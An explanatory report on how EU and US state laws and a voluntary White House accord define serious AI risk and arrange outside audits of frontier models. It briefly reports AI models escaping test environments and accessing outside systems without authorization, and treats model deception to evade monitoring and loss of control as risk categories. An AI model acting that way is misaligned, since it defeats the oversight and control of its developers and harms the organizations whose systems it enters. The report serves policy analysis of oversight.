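# Who defines AI risk and who audits frontier models

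## What does it mean to define AI risk and to audit a frontier model?

In a frontier AI audit, outsiders check the claims, tests and practices of a company that builds one of the most capable AI models, and compare what they find with stated criteria. Accountants have long done something similar with company finances, but the practice is new in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditing in the full sense they had in mind did not yet exist. They come from more than twenty organizations, several of which assess AI models themselves. Until recently, the companies that build these models did most of the risk assessment themselves. Then the European Union and three US states passed laws on severe risks from such models, and in September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes outside auditing. The laws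 and the accord differ on which dangers count, who may look for them, and who is qualified to do so.

### Models and training compute

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. US legislators use the term "foundation model" for much the same thing. The bill for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defined a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so models lose the label as better ones appear. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests.

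Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators have mostly used training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, while California, New York and Illinois chose 10²⁶, ten times as many. Ten thousand machines, each performing a million billion operations a second, would reach the EU's threshold after running continuously for about twelve days.

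Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3. GPT-4 is therefore above the European threshold and well below the American one. Training at the lower scale is expensive, but many firms can afford it. Anthropic's chief executive said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

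Compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) sets out the case for using it, which is that models with more training compute tend to score higher on benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons the measure has weakened. Developers now put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. They also use more compute to run the finished model, which improves its answers without further training. The Illinois bill counts reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ total but not the compute used to run the model, so two models with the same legal total may differ a good deal in ability.

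A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ operations, and in May 2025 the group's median projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. The American laws place their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York also requires that the training compute cost more than $100 million, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

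Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model has crossed a compute threshold, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI then has to infer it from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, so only the developer knows whether a model close to the threshold has crossed it.

### Safety frameworks

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the developers' industry body, describes how these frameworks usually work. Testers first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds mitigations (such as filters on dangerous requests), checks whether they work, and decides whether the remaining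 risk is low enough to continue training or release the model.

Defining AI risk mostly means deciding where to set the threshold and how much remaining risk to accept. In a voluntary framework, the developer makes both decisions. The Illinois law will require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it from January 2028, but they will still choose their own thresholds.

### One claim, checked four ways

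People use "evaluation", "review" and "audit" loosely, and the differences are easiest to see in an example. In this one, a developer's risk report, its written argument about the dangers of its model, contains this sentence: "Our model gives people without laboratory training no meaningful help in making a biological weapon." The developer and all the numbers that follow are invented.

**The developer's own evaluation.** An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a developer's staff might ask a model 200 questions about laboratory procedures and find that it answers 58% correctly. If the company's framework sets the danger threshold at 70%, the staff would conclude that the model is not dangerous by that standard. They know the model better than anyone else, but their employer wants to release it.

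In an outside evaluation, a biosecurity group gets access to the model and runs its own tests. It might repeat the same 200 questions with the same scoring, which would expose mistakes in how the company's staff ran the test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such repeats sometimes reveal a scoring error, or a model whose answers change with small differences in wording. The group might instead use a different method, such as watching novices plan laboratory work with the model's help or using prompts to try to get around its safeguards. Either way, the public gains a second measurement but learns little about how the company handled the first one.

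In an **external review**, a reviewer looks for weak steps in the developer's written case without building a separate one. The reviewer might ask whether the 200 questions measure the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of textbook microbiology, why 70% is the danger point, and whether the developer assumed that an attacker would have no training and no accomplices. A reviewer can do all this from documents, and so may miss a fault that appears only when somebody runs the test.

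In an audit, an auditor checks the company's claims and practices against stated criteria, using evidence from inside the company. For example, the auditor checks whether the staff tested the same model that customers received, whether managers set the 70% threshold before or after they saw the 58%, and whether anyone ran a harder test and left out the result. If the framework requires a senior officer to approve the release, the auditor looks for a record of the approval. The auditor may also repeat tests and criticize arguments, but the audit's product is a finding on whether the claims are true and whether the company met the criteria.

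Brundage and colleagues define a frontier audit using the same elements. Auditors use deep, secure access to non-public information to verify specific claims and to evaluate a company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues also propose AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much confidence an audit can support.

In practice, people in the field use these terms more loosely. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, an independent evaluation group, among the first audits at the lowest level of their scale. METR was assessing Anthropic's own pilot report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, so "external review" is the more exact name. The Accord is also imprecise. It says each company should work with an independent "auditor or evaluator", according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The label on a contract doesn't show whether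 a company has bought a second set of test scores or an inspection of its internal records, which are very different services.

### Why the criteria have to come first

The auditor in the example can find out whether the developer followed its framework, but has no basis for judging whether 70% is a sensible threshold unless someone has set a standard for how much help is too much.

Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped to shape the Illinois law and sees this as its main limit. In WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), he describes a company that promises to take four steps, takes them, and has an evaluator confirm it, even though the model is still risky to release. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposed the audit requirement. Its representative told legislators that private auditors would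 have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Wisor wants more outside scrutiny and TechNet wanted less, but both described audits that lack an independent standard for judging whether a model is safe.

The law's reference to "generally accepted auditing standards" does not supply a criterion for judging a model's risk. Such standards govern how an auditor plans the work, gathers evidence and reports, but they do not set how much help with a pathogen is too much. California's bill SB 813 at least ties the audit to a criterion. A State Assembly analysis describes the bill's "covered audit" as a check either for compliance with state law or under an "advanced safety standard", though someone still has to write an adequate standard.

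Vague claims cause a similar problem. Outsiders who work with developers mostly measure models and seldom verify particular statements. Brundage and colleagues say this is partly because companies tend to set a very high bar for unacceptable risk and to be imprecise about how well their mitigations work. In the invented sentence, "meaningful help" is too vague to check. The developer could instead have written that novices with the model succeed no more often than novices with a search engine, which an auditor could check.

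Detailed criteria can go out of date quickly in this field, an objection the National Law Review raises to rules that prescribe every technical safeguard. That is a good reason to keep criteria easy to revise. An audit is still useful when the criteria lack detail, because it can catch a company that has broken its own promises. But a clean result then means only that the company kept its promises, and a reader could easily take it to mean that the model is safe.

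Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the Accord's signatories later met administration officials to discuss how to carry it out. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They may therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are in place.

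### Three disputed powers

Much of the argument over frontier AI oversight is about who should hold three powers. One is the power to define risk, which means deciding which harms count and how serious a harm must be to warrant action. European law uses the term "systemic risk" and the American state laws use "catastrophic risk", and the two terms cover different harms.

How well an auditor can examine a model depends on what evidence the auditor can see. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators get the same access to a model as any customer. The few who get more usually do so under confidential contracts, and the developer has a large say in the timing, the scope and what the evaluator may publish.

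Someone also has to judge who counts as independent. The Accord calls for independent assessment but does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) objects to this gap in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the Accord does leave these points unspecified.

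A government can take one of these powers without taking the others. Illinois legislators defined catastrophic risk and required an annual audit, but the developer picks the auditor.

### The regimes and how they bind

What happens to a company that falls short depends on how a regime binds it. Illinois's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Accord carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge; President Trump called it "morally binding". The main regimes are these:

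- **EU AI Act:** a statute, with duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.
- **EU Code of Practice (July 2025):** a voluntary code tied to that statute, which developers may use to show that they comply with it.
- **California's SB 53 (September 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (December 2025):** statutes that impose safety, transparency and reporting duties on large developers.
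- **Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (July 2026):** a statute with similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028.
- **California's SB 813 (September 2026):** a statute on how private verification organizations may assess AI models; CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.
- **The White House Accord (September 2026):** a promise by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to set up internal controls, outside auditing and board oversight.
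- **The federal framework for vetting models before release (August 2026):** also voluntary, with criteria that the White House has no plans to publish, as Forlini reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).
- **The companies' own safety frameworks:** promises, except where a statute such as Illinois's obliges a developer to comply with what it has published.

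## What counts as a serious AI risk in today's laws and codes?

EU law defines systemic risk to cover harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, with no minimum number of victims. California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk more narrowly, covering only mass casualties or very large property damage to which a model contributes in one of three listed ways. A developer may therefore have to assess a danger under EU law that none of the three state laws covers.

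### Systemic risk in the EU

Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk must meet three conditions, which *Systemic Risk (AI Definition)*, an online note on the Act, paraphrases. First, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Second, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, through either its reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Third, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the companies that build products on the model and on to their customers.

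The first part narrows the definition most. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A risk that older and weaker models pose just as much falls outside the definition, however serious it is. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety rules call this the core of the definition. Their statement opens *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of those rules from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

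The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the Act's rules on which models pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that level as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the criteria, including the number of parameters (the numerical values learned in training) and the size or quality of the training data. According to the European Commission's guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive.

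Article 3(65) names areas of harm, and the Code of Practice adds particular dangers. In the Code's safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list four risks that every developer who signs must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to design or acquire a weapon.
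- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

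Signatories must also search for systemic risks beyond these four. They start from the five areas of harm in the Act and draw up a list of what could go wrong. The Code gives them examples, which range from major accidents and threats to democratic processes to privacy, the environment, non-human welfare and the concentration of power. They then check each risk against three essential characteristics, which restate the parts of Article 3(65), and six contributing ones. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it:

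- grows with the model's capabilities;
- grows with the number of users;
- can materialise faster than people can respond;
- can set off other risks;
- is hard or impossible to reverse;
- lets a few people or events cause disproportionate harm.

A developer whose chatbot may be damaging teenagers' mental health would have reason to put that risk on its list, because public mental health is one of the Code's examples. It would then look at how many teenagers use the chatbot, how quickly the harm develops and whether it depends on the model's most advanced capabilities. The developer itself decides whether the risk is systemic. The Code does encourage caution, because signatories accept that they should project current trends in adoption and research forward, so a risk that is small today may still belong on the list.

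A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to comply with the Act, and signing is not conclusive evidence that a company complies.

### Catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm alert, describes Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to those in California and New York. California legislators wrote the definition first, and the copy archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) matches the Illinois General Assembly's text almost word for word.

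In all three states, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

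- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The casualty threshold is more than 50 victims, and serious injuries count the same as deaths. Property includes intangible property, so the theft of digital assets could qualify. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes falls in the value of shares. None of the three laws defines "single incident", so it is unclear whether ten linked attacks in a week would count as one incident or ten.

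Because of the condition on human oversight, the second item on the list doesn't cover attacks that people supervise. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack counts only if the model also escapes someone's control or helps with one of the listed weapons. The EU Code has no such condition. Its cyber risk category covers what a model enables, including attacks that people carry out with a model's help.

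The states also exclude risks from information that anyone can find in much the same form outside a foundation model, and risks from lawful federal government activity. Harm from a model combined with other software is excluded if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

All of this applies only to models above the 10²⁶ threshold. Any developer of such a model, whatever its size, must report serious incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, among other duties. It must publish and follow a safety framework only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train one of the largest models in the world without having to publish or follow a framework.

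New York amended its law to follow California's more closely, and the governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* (2026). The original bill covered models that had both passed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue test. Some later summaries still describe the old law. Levi and colleagues list the $100 million condition, and a law-firm article on Mondaq (2026) gives New York a casualty threshold of 100 people. Neither figure is in the amended definitions, which use the same numbers as California's.

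The states set a much lower bar for the incidents that developers must report than for catastrophic risks. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person is injured, that is a "critical safety incident", although the risk of one injury could never count as a catastrophic risk. Even if nobody is hurt, the term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

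### The areas named in the Accord

The White House Accord does not define a term for serious risk. In the closest passage, quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They also promise to ensure that the models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

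The word "like" makes the list open-ended. It omits nuclear and radiological weapons, but one company could reasonably include them and another could reasonably leave out manipulation. The promise on unintended access is more definite. It is also wider than the state laws in one respect, because it applies even if a model breaks into only one computer and does no damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links this promise to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar escapes from testing.

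The signatories may still define the areas more precisely. Reuters reports that they agreed to announce, by the end of December 2026, a process for internal controls that monitor alignment around "critical areas".

### The definitions compared

| | EU AI Act and Code | California, New York, Illinois | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Term** | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk | None |
| **Models covered** | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can designate others | Above 10²⁶ operations | "Frontier models", with no number |
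| **Developers covered** | Any size | Any size, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Six signatories |
| **Minimum harm** | "Significant impact" on the EU market | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | None |
| **Single incident required** | No | Yes | No |
| **Named dangers** | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation, plus an open search | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, evading control | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, unintended access to systems |
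| **Main exclusions** | Risks that are not specific to the most advanced capabilities | Publicly available information, lawful federal activity, no material contribution by the model | None named |

### Four cases

A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train is at five times the European threshold and half the American one. EU law therefore presumes that it poses systemic risk. The developer can contest this with evidence about the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). It might well succeed, since the model may be far from the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took about nine times as much compute.

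The developer of this model has no obligations under the three states' laws. Those laws count a risk as catastrophic only if it involves a frontier model, so a model of this size cannot pose one in the legal sense, even if it could help someone build a weapon. That changes if the developer later adds 6 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. Under the Accord, the answer depends on whether a signatory built the model and regards it as a frontier model.

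In the second case, a group uses expert advice from a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to make a nerve agent, then releases it in a railway station, killing 60 people. A developer who could foresee this would have to count it as a risk under all the regimes. It meets the state laws' criteria because a single incident kills more than 50 people and the model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon. The Code covers chemical weapons without a minimum number of deaths, and the Accord names chemical threats.

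Small changes to the facts take the case out of the state definition. If the group kills 20 people in each of three separate attacks, no single incident passes 50. If it builds a conventional bomb with the model's help, the definition doesn't cover that kind of weapon. If the model only repeated instructions that were already on public websites, the exclusion for public information applies. The Code's list of four risks would still cover the three attacks but not the conventional bomb, which a signatory would have to identify in its own search as a risk to safety or public security.

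Suppose a political organization uses a model to hold private conversations with ten million voters, adapting its arguments and lies to each one, and changes the result of an election. This is close to the Code's description of harmful manipulation, so every signatory must assess it. It meets none of the state laws' criteria, because nobody is killed or injured, a vote isn't property in the ordinary sense, and persuasion is not among the listed kinds of conduct. The Accord does not name manipulation either.

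It is less clear whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk under the Code. For example, a model that banks and employers use to rank applicants might score members of one ethnic group slightly lower in five million decisions. The Code mentions non-discrimination among its examples and discriminatory bias among the possible sources of systemic risk, but discrimination is not one of the four risks that signatories must always assess. The harm in this example meets the requirement of spreading at scale, because many companies have built the same model into their products. It may fail the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, since much weaker models also produce biased rankings. Signatories could therefore use the text to defend either including or omitting this risk.

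The state laws on frontier models do not cover the discrimination case, because there is no single incident and biased ranking is not one of the listed kinds of conduct, however much it harms applicants. This was a choice about the scope of these laws. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most other state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. An applicant may be protected by other laws, but the developer does not have to discuss the problem in its frontier safety framework.

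### What a compute threshold misses

A model below a compute threshold may still be dangerous if it has powerful tools or the wrong users. California's legislators found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

The laws also differ in which compute they explicitly count. A developer can use a large model to generate training data for a small one, which may then perform much better than its own training run would suggest. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives the Act's reasoning, includes the compute used to generate synthetic data in the total. The state laws list the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications but don't mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that the compute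 used to generate it doesn't count.

A threshold can also cover too many models. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter wrote that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, and warned that the EU's threshold might soon cover more than the most advanced models. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest the presumption, or look at measures other than compute. The Future of Life Institute's online text of Article 51 still had the original figure in September 2026. The American threshold will face the same problem later. A 2026 Mondaq summary of the Illinois law cites a projection of more than 200 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030.

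Legislators still use compute because developers can estimate it before training begins, while capability tests need a model to test. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and notes that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities only after its release. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must prefer criteria that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute is simple and can be estimated early, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because many developers keep the figure secret.

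One alternative to a compute threshold is to let an official decide which models count. The Mondaq summary describes a recent federal executive order for a voluntary scheme that includes no compute figure and leaves the definition of a frontier model to the director of the National Security Agency. An official can respond to a surprisingly capable small model that a fixed compute threshold would miss, but a company planning a training run cannot know in advance what the official will decide.

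The EU's arrangement handles errors better than the states'. Its threshold is a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model should be exempt, and the Commission can decide to include a smaller model. These decisions require staff who can judge the evidence, and in 2025 the Code's chairs thought the Commission had far too few. The states' threshold needs almost no staff to apply, but only new legislation can correct a wrong classification. California's annual review produces only recommendations and does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, including its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

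### Narrow or broad?

The case for a narrow definition is that companies, regulators and auditors can apply it consistently. A threshold of "more than 50 people" leaves less room for argument than "society as a whole". A short list of risks also lets the limited number of expert testers focus on the worst outcomes, and it limits the burden on smaller companies, a stated aim of California's legislators. A broader definition that covers harmful manipulation also raises a political problem. A state that required companies to prevent such manipulation would have to decide which political persuasion is harmful, and many people would not want officials or AI companies to make that judgment.

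A narrow definition still requires judgment, because developers have to apply it before an attack happens, when there are no victims to count. They must judge whether an event with more than 50 victims is foreseeable, whether the risk is material, and whether the model would contribute materially to it. The threshold specifies how severe the outcome must be but not how likely. Two careful teams could look at the same test results and disagree on all three judgments.

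One argument for a broad definition is that harm can build up across incidents. A model that contributed to 40 deaths in each of 25 incidents would have contributed to 1,000 deaths without ever meeting the states' threshold. Damage to an election or to people's rights doesn't translate naturally into casualties or dollars, and it may be just as hard to reverse. A broad definition also gives developers a reason to look for dangers that nobody foresaw when the law was written.

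A company that must consider risks as varied as privacy, non-human welfare and pandemics in the same exercise may assess them all superficially. Words such as "significant" also give the company a lot of discretion, and an outside auditor would struggle to show that the company had used it badly.

The Code's combination of a fixed list and an open search seems better than either approach alone. An auditor can check whether a developer assessed the four named risks, and the search can identify others. The weakness, as the discrimination case shows, is that the developer can exclude a widespread harm by deciding that it is not specific enough to advanced models.

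The states could keep a numerical threshold and still fix part of the problem by counting the casualties a model contributes to over a year, instead of in a single incident. That would cover the 25 incidents and the three smaller nerve-agent attacks, but not the manipulated election. It would also require someone to trace scattered deaths back to a particular model, which is much harder than investigating one disaster.

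## Who has the authority to write those definitions?

Only a legislature can change a state's definition of catastrophic risk, so counting casualties over a year would require a new statute in each of the three states. In the EU, more groups share the authority. Legislators wrote the broad definition of systemic risk, thirteen outside experts chose the dangers that every signatory of the Code must assess, and the European Commission can change which models fall under the rules. In the United States, state and federal politicians still disagree about which of them should define these risks.

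### How the EU delegated the details

The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) explains that legislators added them later, as these models drew more attention. The legislators settled the general wording of Article 3(65) themselves and left much of the detail to a code. Article 56 required the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules on these models, to encourage and facilitate the drafting. *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Lacourt, 2024) lists a taxonomy of systemic risks among the subjects to cover.

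Thirteen independent experts drew up the text, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Companies, academics, civil-society groups and rightsholders contributed through four working groups and a consultation. Gil Gasiola puts the number of participants at more than 1,400, while Torchio and Goodgeri (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, say nearly 1,000. Most of them commented on a text that others were writing. Torchio and Goodgeri, writing for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, also point out that no EU legislation sets a procedure for drafting such codes. The Commission therefore had a lot of discretion over how this one was drafted.

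The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states' governments, then had to decide whether the finished Code was adequate. Both have confirmed that it is, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The Code is a legal stopgap that developers can use to show compliance until European standards take effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The AI Act relies on two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write those standards, and Torchio and Goodgeri expect the work to take up to three years. Under the Act, developers who follow the official standards get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply. The Act does not give the Code this status, although CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, says that the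 Code's signatories get the presumption too. A private standards committee could therefore write rules with more legal weight than the thirteen experts' Code.

### The risks that every signatory must assess

The experts published three drafts before the final Code, and the status of fundamental rights changed along the way.

| Version | Main list of risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| **First draft, November 2024** | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Possible further areas, such as public health |
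| **Second draft, December 2024** | "Systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and loss of oversight | "Additional risks for consideration", including fundamental rights, infrastructure and public security |
| **Third draft, March 2025** | Main tier kept | "Other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks" |
| **Final Code, July 2025** | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | A compulsory search for further systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights |

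The first draft gave large-scale discrimination the same status as chemical weapons. Signatories had to base their risk assessment on the whole taxonomy, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*. Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice* gives the category as "large-scale illegal discrimination", so the duty would have covered only conduct that was already illegal.

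The second draft split the risks into two tiers. According to Torchio and Goodgeri, large-scale discrimination was among the concerns that became optional. Critics objected that the split contradicted Article 3(65), which names fundamental rights alongside public health and safety without ranking them. The drafters kept both tiers in the third draft and gave the lower one an even weaker title. Critics then accused them of putting corporate interests ahead of human rights.

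Developers, with support from US officials, opposed strict measures on risk and copyright and repeatedly said they would not sign. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission and to dedicated workshops. Experts from the working groups complained that the Commission became much less transparent around the time of the third draft.

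The final text has no optional tier, but discrimination still ranks below the four compulsory risks because a signatory can decide that it isn't systemic. Torchio and Goodgeri welcome the change as the end of the hierarchy, which seems too generous. Even they want the AI Office to add discrimination to the compulsory list at the next review, due by 2027.

The order of events fits the charge that lobbying moved discrimination down the list, but doesn't prove it. The drafters also had a legal reason to move it, since discrimination may not be specific enough to the most advanced models to count under Article 3(65). Developers also didn't get everything they wanted, because the final text kept outside evaluation, which Gil Gasiola calls a controversial provision.

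### Who signed, and what refusal means

The Commission's list had 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 when the first signatures came in. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list.

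xAI's choice answered a question that lawyers had left open. Two weeks earlier, Gil Gasiola had thought the Act might allow only developers without systemic-risk models to sign selectively, by leaving out the safety chapter. xAI did the reverse, and the Commission accepted it. The company must now use "alternative adequate means" to show that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

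According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that refuses to sign must show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Meta therefore has to show for itself that its methods satisfy the law, while a signatory can point to measures the Commission has already accepted.

Signing the EU code of practice brought the most benefit in the first year, because the AI Office promised to treat signatories that fell short of the code during that time as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

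Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to investigate developers, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Fines are for breaches of the Act, so Meta faces the same maximum as other developers. CSET thinks the Code also signals how much rigour officials may expect from companies that choose another way to comply. If so, Meta may have to match the rigour of a Code it rejected. It would also have less influence on how officials interpret the Code, because the signatories have a joint taskforce with the AI Office to keep the Code's application consistent.

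### Who can change the text later

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Either the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change by objecting within three months. The Commission can also designate individual models without this procedure. These powers let it change which developers must look for systemic risks, but not the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

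The Code's four compulsory risks are easier to change than the compute threshold, since they are in a voluntary document that the AI Office can revise without a vote in Parliament. That is odd, because adding discrimination to the list would probably matter more to the public than moving the threshold.

California's officials have less power than the Commission because their annual review only produces recommendations for legislators. Elected politicians therefore keep control of the definition, but an outdated number may stay in force until they find time to update it.

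### The federal challenge to state laws

In the United States, federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI risk, so the states' definitions still stand. An early attempt to block them failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

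President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also told officials to identify "onerous" state laws, withhold some broadband money from the states that had them, and draft a federal law to override them. The draft was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

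The frontier laws were possible targets from the start. Payne (2025) reports in *White House Executive Order* that a leaked draft of the order mentioned California's AI law, though the final version named only Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Two members of Congress later asked the Commerce Department to put New York's RAISE Act on its list of onerous laws, according to S&P Global (2026).

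A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The task force had to persuade a court that a law was unconstitutional or conflicted with existing federal rules. Payne doubts that the argument about conflict with federal rules is strong while Congress has set no standard. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, has argued at each step that the administration lacks the power to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By late November 2026 the task force had not won a court ruling settling the question.

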